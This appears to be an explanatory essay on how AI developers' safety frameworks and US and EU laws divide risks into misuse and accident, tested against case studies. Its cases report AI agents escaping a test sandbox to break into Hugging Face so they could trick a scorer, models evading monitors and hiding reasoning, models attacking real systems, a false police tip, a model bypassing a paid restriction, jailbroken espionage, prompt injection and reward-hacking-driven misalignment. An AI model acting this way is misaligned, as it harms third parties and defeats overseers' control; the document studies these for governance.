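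## How do AI companies and laws use the division?

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written rules that tie their safeguards to what a model can do. Within those rules, they use the division between misuse and accident to decide which safeguards a capable model needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for doing so. It groups risks by the safeguards that would reduce them, and those safeguards depend largely on who, if anyone, is trying to do harm.

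### Sorting risks by adversary

Shah and colleagues describe four areas of risk:

- Misuse, where a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by having it help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows are wrong.
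- Mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line that needed maintenance.
- Structural risks, where many people, organisations or AI systems cause the harm between them and no single one is at fault.

In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system. Mistakes and structural risks have no adversary.

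Misalignment and mistakes are both accidents in the usual sense, but separating them is useful because ordinary testing works much better on mistakes. An engineer who tests the power-grid agent in enough situations will probably discover that it ignores maintenance records, but a misaligned agent might behave well whenever it detects a test.

To prevent misuse, developers rely on refusals, monitoring, user vetting and protection of the model's weights from theft. To prevent misalignment, they first try to train a model that does what people want. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can access and monitor what it does. Developers therefore use monitoring and access limits for both purposes, applying them to users to prevent misuse and to the model to contain misalignment.

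Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. They recommend using the safeguards for both. This answers much of the complaint that real cases fit more than one category, because listing a case under two headings does little harm when a developer is choosing safeguards. The overlap is a harder problem for a court that has to assign blame.

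In defining misalignment, Shah and colleagues stretch "knowingly" to include a bias that a model has learned and doesn't try to hide, so it can be hard to tell misalignment from a mistake. They also define misuse and misalignment by what the developer wanted, so neither category would cover a company that used its own model against a rival.

Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" defines mistakes as a category of risk, then leaves them out of the rest of the paper. It argues that standard safety engineering has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI, though it acknowledges that this partly reflects its high bar for "severe". Biologists might be less confident, since Gryphon Scientific rated accidents and misuse about equally serious in research on dangerous viruses.

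### What a capability threshold does

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability at which a developer or law requires added safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

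OpenAI first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then chooses tests for the abilities that such harm would require. Testers use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, since an attacker may get around refusals. OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because someone may later get more out of the same model. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and recommends what to do.

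In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model widely inside the company. It must also protect the weights from theft. Employees are less likely than strangers to misuse a model, but a model that is good at hacking could break out of its test environment or evade monitoring no matter who is using it. OpenAI worried that such a model could leave it unable to track any other risk.

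Whether a model crosses OpenAI's capability threshold does not depend on anyone's intent. The division between misuse and accident matters afterwards, when OpenAI has to show that its safeguards work. For malicious users, the company can argue that the model refuses harmful requests even from people skilled at evading refusals, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. None of these arguments shows that the model is safe when it acts on its own. For that, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot complete long tasks by itself, that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop a harmful action, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

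The requirements are different for biology, where a model reaches High if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then guard against misuse and theft. The framework's main list adds no safeguards against misalignment at this level, which makes sense as long as a person has to do the laboratory work. If the model can also carry out long tasks without direction, a separate provision calls for a report on misalignment safeguards in any area where it has reached High.

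### The Astra models and the "Critical" rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

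OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found a way to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are mainly evidence for the first condition.

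In December the British government's testers provided evidence for the second. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported. The results were:

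| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and both Astra models as Critical, so the test cleanly separated the two levels. The institute said its results support the Critical rating.

The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. This makes the test a poor guide to what a member of the public could do with Astra, but it is the right way to measure capability under OpenAI's framework. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes two limits that matter more for the rating: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, though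 12 successes in 12 attempts suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra had more ability than the test required.

The test measured what the models could do when testers told them to attack. Its results are equally relevant to attacks ordered by a criminal and attacks a model makes without being told to, but they can't show how likely either is.

#### Separate evidence for users and for the model

OpenAI looked for separate evidence on what it calls two pathways to harm: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. To test the first, it tried prompts designed to get around refusals, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59%. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model, and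 it makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra tried it in none.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring can miss misbehavior, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks security rules less often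 overall.

### How OpenAI's rules changed after its two pauses

OpenAI has paused some of its most advanced work twice since the summer. The first pause followed the preliminary evidence about Astra and a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

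Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds in general have this weakness, because a safeguard that starts only when a model is known to be dangerous will start too late whenever the developer underestimates the model.

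The new rules reduce this problem by extending monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, monitoring covers any tool use.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

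OpenAI also put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by a model and cut more of its research off from the internet. It designed the barriers so that breaking through one would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

The second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. During this pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

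In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's rules by stage of development. It calls for isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring before and during use by staff, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that training now takes place offline, that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects an internet connection, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That time excludes how long people need to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

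OpenAI treats misuse as a separate category only in the last stage, when outsiders can use the model. During research, it relies mainly on containment, which works whether a model is misaligned or an engineer makes a careless mistake.

OpenAI kept some of its earlier promises better than others. Its 2025 framework called for halting further development of any Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and in August OpenAI stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new security requirements. The company had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still promising a revision on 18 August, and it released Astra on 3 September.

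Until November, OpenAI also largely judged its own compliance. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would begin evaluating its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other companies' frameworks have a similar structure. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse. DeepMind treats misalignment separately and calls that part exploratory. Shah and colleagues explain that, for misuse, DeepMind first tests a model without safeguards and adds them only if the model is capable enough to cause severe harm.

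Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and a separate one for sabotage by Anthropic's own models. The sabotage threshold depends partly on how much access people give a model and how heavily they rely on it. A model might therefore reach this threshold because a company gave it access to more systems, even if its capabilities hadn't improved.

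The companies differ most over what should make them stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready among the features that company policies share. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued days before OpenAI's August announcement that it did not need to slow down. It cited a 186-page risk report and considered a pause unnecessary while its measures held.

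*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan for common limits that OpenAI proposed late in the year. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of thresholds, and the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would lie or how a developer would pass. It argued that a company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors, so the plan is partly a response to structural risk.

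### The EU Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code lists four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

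California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. In May 2026, OpenAI published one document to comply with both the Code and the California law (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the Code's four risks. Its definition of CBRN risk covers "attacks or accidents", but its tiers measure only how much a model would help someone create a dangerous agent. They include no separate test of whether a model gives unsafe advice to an honest laboratory worker. The tiers still offer some indirect protection against accidents, because a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen also keeps a careless student from trying.

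OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, which it describes as largely exploratory, also measure ability. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, even if it never tries to evade monitoring. A capability test can therefore show how dangerous a misaligned model would be, but not whether the model is misaligned.

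#### Supervision instead of intent in California

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks that involve one of three kinds of event. The first is a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, which is mostly misuse. The second is a model acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

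California's rule on cyberattacks in effect depends on how closely a person supervised the model, not on whether anyone intended harm. An attack could qualify if a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank and then leaves it unsupervised, or if an agent begins the attack on its own. If the criminal directs every step, the attack probably does not qualify, although this is the clearest misuse of the three.

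Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve actual harm. However, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The law does not require developers to report a user who tricks a model into dropping its safeguards but does no harm.

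New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version treated theft, malicious use, accidental release and escape of a model's weights as one kind of reportable incident, so a company would not have had to establish a motive before reporting. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

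The table compares the companies' frameworks with the laws and the Code.

| Rules | Main harms covered | What triggers duties | Separate duties for misuse and loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Measured capability | Yes for High cyber models; Critical models need protection against both |
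| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by models, automated research | Capability and, for sabotage, the model's access | Separate thresholds |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist control | Measured capability | Yes, but the part on misalignment is exploratory |
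| EU Code of Practice | CBRN harm, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | General capability, which the law presumes above a set amount of training computation; incidents | Separate assessments under the same procedure |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, models that evade control | Training computation and company revenue; incidents | Extra duties on deceptive models and on internal use |
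| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 |

None of these rules takes effect because of a user's purpose. The laws use training computation as a rough sign of capability because a regulator can check it without testing the model. OpenAI wants Congress to rely on capability too. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules that would apply only to the few companies with the most capable models. He also wanted developers to notify an organisation if, during development or testing, their models bypass its security without permission and then access, alter or destroy protected systems or data. The organisation would get this notice whether the cause was a misaligned model or a badly built test.

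### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement an accord that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The reported commitments concern how a company runs itself and apply in the same way to misuse and accidents. The minimum standards could still treat the two differently.

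### Duties that depend on the division

The division changes some of developers' duties. A model rated High for cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against misalignment before wide internal use, so a company that keeps such a model to itself can skip some of the misuse safeguards but not the misalignment safeguards. California requires large developers to manage the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight, even if no outsider can reach it. The state also requires developers to report deceptive models, even if the models have not hurt anyone.

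The division matters less as models become more capable. At the Critical level, OpenAI must guard against both misuse and accidents during development and after release, so the categories no longer determine which protections a model needs. They still help the company organise its evidence and design each safeguard. For example, when OpenAI's misalignment monitor stops an agent in ChatGPT, the system may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. This review is useful if the agent has exceeded its instructions, but not if the user is a criminal who wanted the action. In that case, OpenAI needs a different safeguard that does not rely on the user's approval.

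Ordinary mistakes get much less attention. OpenAI's framework has headings for malicious users and misaligned models, and DeepMind's researchers set mistakes aside. If the power-grid agent caused a deadly blackout through an honest mistake about a line, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would probably not cover it, because the agent would not have evaded control or done anything resembling the listed crimes. The EU Code would require a developer to report a serious and irreversible disruption of the grid, whatever the cause, within two days of learning that its model was involved.

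## When an AI agent causes the harm, is it misuse or accident?

A person who gives a task to an AI agent may choose the goal but none of the steps. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to get a refund on a plane ticket, and the agent forges a doctor's note and sends it to the airline. The traveller wanted only the money back, and the developer wanted an agent that does its tasks honestly, so neither intended the forgery. But the forgery wasn't a slip, because the agent wrote the note to get the refund.

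The forgery counts as an accident because no person intended it, just as no one intended the cleaning robot to knock over the vase, but the airline would probably call it fraud. This problem doesn't arise with a hammer or a spreadsheet, because neither chooses any steps.

Agents sometimes do things that their own reasoning shows the user would object to. METR (2025) monitored the reasoning that models wrote during its tests and found that the models recognise cheating as contrary to what users want "and cheat anyway". METR attributed this to misalignment. Google DeepMind's researchers likewise define misalignment as harm that a system causes knowingly.

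An investigator can study an agent's aims without settling whether a model can intend anything as a person does. They can read the agent's reasoning, look at what it did, and run it again with one fact changed. If the agent stops forging notes when the airline no longer asks for them, the forgery was a means to the refund. In this limited sense, a model's intention is the result its steps seem aimed at.

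### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on a channel OpenAI had not approved, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model.

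Neither company knew at first who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. Until then, Hugging Face had to respond as it would to any other attack, because it could not know the attacker's intentions.

OpenAI's staff intended the agents to hack, but only within the exercise. There was no outside user. OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot check how clearly the prompt set the limits.

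METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the records and found that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems, and they wanted to trick the scorer into accepting those answers. OpenAI's earlier explanation, relayed by The Decoder, was that they broke in to steal the solutions to the test. The agents attacked a real company deliberately, but partly because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

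METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The comparison conveys how thorough the agents were, but it may mislead about whom they wanted to fool, because students who tamper with footage want to deceive their teachers. Greenblatt found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and aimed most of their concealment at the scoring software.

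OpenAI's own errors were more familiar. Its monitoring did not alert the staff running the test. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI gave the agents far more room to reason than its customers get. Forlini reported that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. An AI safety group sued the company over the break-in, and California did too in November.

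"Accident" describes OpenAI's part quite well, since the company was careless and meant no harm to Hugging Face, but it describes the agents' part badly. The evidence about the agents' motives is limited, however. The outside researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. They did not believe that this agent had deceived them, but Axios reported that they could not confirm this.

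### How Anthropic changed its mind about similar incidents

Anthropic has had smaller incidents of the same kind. In four cases, Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly and left the connection open.

On 30 July Anthropic described the three cases it then knew about as closer to operational failures. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote. It now attributed the attacks to misalignment and named two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish the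 task even though this could cause harm.

The clearest evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic restarted it from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but they hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

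The other two models behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided it was a replica. It stopped when it learned that the internet was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it because it shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

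These differences would matter in court if the three attackers were people. The research model resembles someone who made a mistake of fact, Opus 4.7 resembles someone who never checked for permission, and Mythos 5 resembles someone who preferred not to know. All three attacks are accidents if only human intentions count. Even the lenient view that the research model made a mistake is doubtful, because it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns.

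All of these can still reasonably be called accidents. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned, and an engineer can fix a network without knowing what a model intended. But such incidents can also happen without a configuration mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access when it tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, as it normally did at the time. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

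Reading a model's reasoning is also a fallible way to judge its intentions. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read written reasoning would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors missed it because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation misled them too. People can get past an intent-based control by forging a prescription or inventing a cover story, but a model can get past a similar control by misleading itself, without planning to mislead anyone else.

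### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described lesser incidents on real websites. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the incidents had minimal real-world impact.

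The best-known incident involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had set to "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of a killer.

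The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quoted the department as calling the delay "unacceptable". The police also objected that the system had presented invented information "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide".

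If a person had sent that tip, it would have been hard to explain as anything but a lie. Anthropic said the model was apparently only producing example content for its task and was not "trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is plausible, because the model left the name and contact fields empty and had nothing to gain from a murder inquiry. It submitted the form deliberately, but it may have treated the form as a sample to complete. Anthropic had told it never to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to leave forms alone. The company had also sent it to random live websites without close supervision. Most of the fault seems to lie in how people designed the test.

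Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its October report to what it calls "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quoted the company's definition, which is that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Bot Mutiny reported, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The researcher had not asked for free access. Because the model worked around a restriction on its own, this is a much clearer case of misalignment than the false murder tip, even though the tip sounds worse.

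### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group of hackers using Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. A handful of the intrusions succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). People chose the targets, but the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

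The hackers approved the main steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. Anthropic gives examples of how little time this took:

| Stage | Model's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

This was misuse, even if the people did little of the work themselves. They wanted the information and knew they had no right to it. Criminal law has long dealt with people who use an unwitting person to do the work. If a man hands an unsuspecting courier a parcel he knows contains a bomb, he is guilty of the attack and the courier is not.

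Claude's position was similar to the courier's. The hackers said they worked for legitimate security firms and convinced the model that it was helping to test defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that looked routine, and hid the wider purpose. As far as Anthropic's account shows, the model was doing a job it had been led to treat as authorised. The hackers acted deliberately, but the model's part in the campaign was closer to a factual mistake.

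Claude also made ordinary errors. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. Making Claude more accurate would make it safer for honest users but also more useful to spies.

The campaign also shows how hard it would be to judge such cases by whether people supervised the AI, as California's SB 53 does for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", yet people authorised every major escalation. A lawyer could argue either way about whether ten minutes of review is meaningful oversight of an attack, though the hackers' intentions would be the same in either case.

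### Hidden instructions from a third party

An agent that reads emails or web pages may find instructions in them that someone else has written for it. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one contains a line, invisible to a human reader, that tells the agent to forward the shop's customer list to a stranger. The agent may obey, because it receives both the owner's request and the email as text, and current models do not always keep the two apart. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this kind of attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) and called it indirect prompt injection.

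The thief in this example means harm but is neither the user nor the developer. The shop owner is the victim. DeepMind's definition of misuse covers only users, so read strictly, it excludes the attack, while Bengio and colleagues' definition of a malfunction would include it. In ordinary language, the thief misused the shop owner's agent.

The model makes much the same kind of mistake here as in the espionage campaign, acting on instructions that misrepresent the situation. But the remedies for misuse that depend on knowing the user work only in the espionage case. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts. Banning the shop owner's account would punish the victim and leave the thief free to send the same email to someone else.

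Even the intention of whoever planted the instructions can be unclear. In July 2025, 404 Media reported that someone had slipped instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said the instructions were badly formatted and had not affected any customers. The person responsible said they had wanted to expose Amazon's weak security. If that is true, they acted deliberately but intended only a warning, like the driver who meant to speed but not to hit anyone. Customers who had installed the assistant faced the same danger whatever the person intended.

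### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

A developer can also produce harmful behaviour while trying to produce something else. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

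The trained model gave answers the researchers judged misaligned 20% of the time on eight selected questions, and 6% of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the effect was, because the researchers had picked the eight questions partly for being interesting. The misaligned answers included advice to do dangerous things and claims that AI should enslave people. The researchers had not trained the model to give such answers, and the original GPT-4o gave none in response to the eight questions.

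The control experiments provide the most evidence about intention. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. In the educational version, the user asked for flawed code, for instance to teach a class about security, so the assistant's equally bad code gave the user what they wanted. When the effect did appear, the models seem to have generalized a pattern of quietly harming the user.

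Researchers soon found that the effect did not depend on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a very small model. The same month, OpenAI researchers reported that they could largely restore an affected model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred harmless examples.

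Those experiments used deliberately bad training data. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) came closer to how companies train models. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding exercises from Claude's development where those methods would work. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported that it hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so. In one test it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time.

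The stated purpose mattered here too. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by at least three quarters. Because the developer had permitted it, the cheating was compliance rather than disobedience, and the model generalised from it differently.

It is hard to say who intended the harm in such a case. A company that mistakenly trained a coding assistant on flawed code would have caused an accident. A criminal who deliberately trained a model to write flawed code would be guilty of misuse, but would not have meant it to give a stranger dangerous medical advice. The person who asked the medical question meant no harm. A model's tendency to give bad answers is weaker evidence of intent than a plan carried out over several hours. These were also experiments without real victims, so no one has yet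 had to decide how to classify such a case.

### Where the three intentions diverge

The table shows what each party seems to have intended. It lists two of the October incidents at Anthropic because the incidents differ.

| Case | User | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No outside user | To test hacking inside the exercise | To learn how the scorer worked by breaking into a real company |
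| False murder tip | No outside user | To have the model try harmless example tasks | Probably to produce sample content |
| Data taken without paying the fee | To get help with statistics | To have a helpful model that respects restrictions | To get the data despite the restriction |
| Espionage campaign | To steal information | To prevent such attacks | To carry out what it was told was a defensive test |
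| Hidden instructions | To get an ordinary job done | To serve the user | To follow instructions, without separating the attacker's from the user's |
| Emergent misalignment | To get an answer to a question | To train in one narrow fault | Unclear; it gives harmful answers without an obvious plan |

Whether the Hugging Face and espionage cases count as misuse or accident depends on whose intention matters. If it is the user's intention, the espionage campaign is plainly misuse and the Hugging Face break-in is an accident. The labels reverse if it is the model's, because the break-in looks deliberate and the espionage looks like an honest mistake. Both were serious intrusions into real organisations, and a model did most of the technical work in each.

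The developers' intentions do little to distinguish the cases. No developer in the table wanted the harm that resulted, except that the researchers in the last row deliberately trained in a narrow fault to see what would happen. The developers differed in how careful they were, but the division between misuse and accident doesn't capture that difference. OpenAI overlooked early warnings, whereas Anthropic detected the spies who had lied to it.

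The hidden instructions show a different gap, because none of the table's three columns covers the person who meant harm. A fourth column for outsiders would fix the table, but a rule that sorts harms by the user's intention would still miss the thief, who is not the user.

### Are most harms still clear cases?

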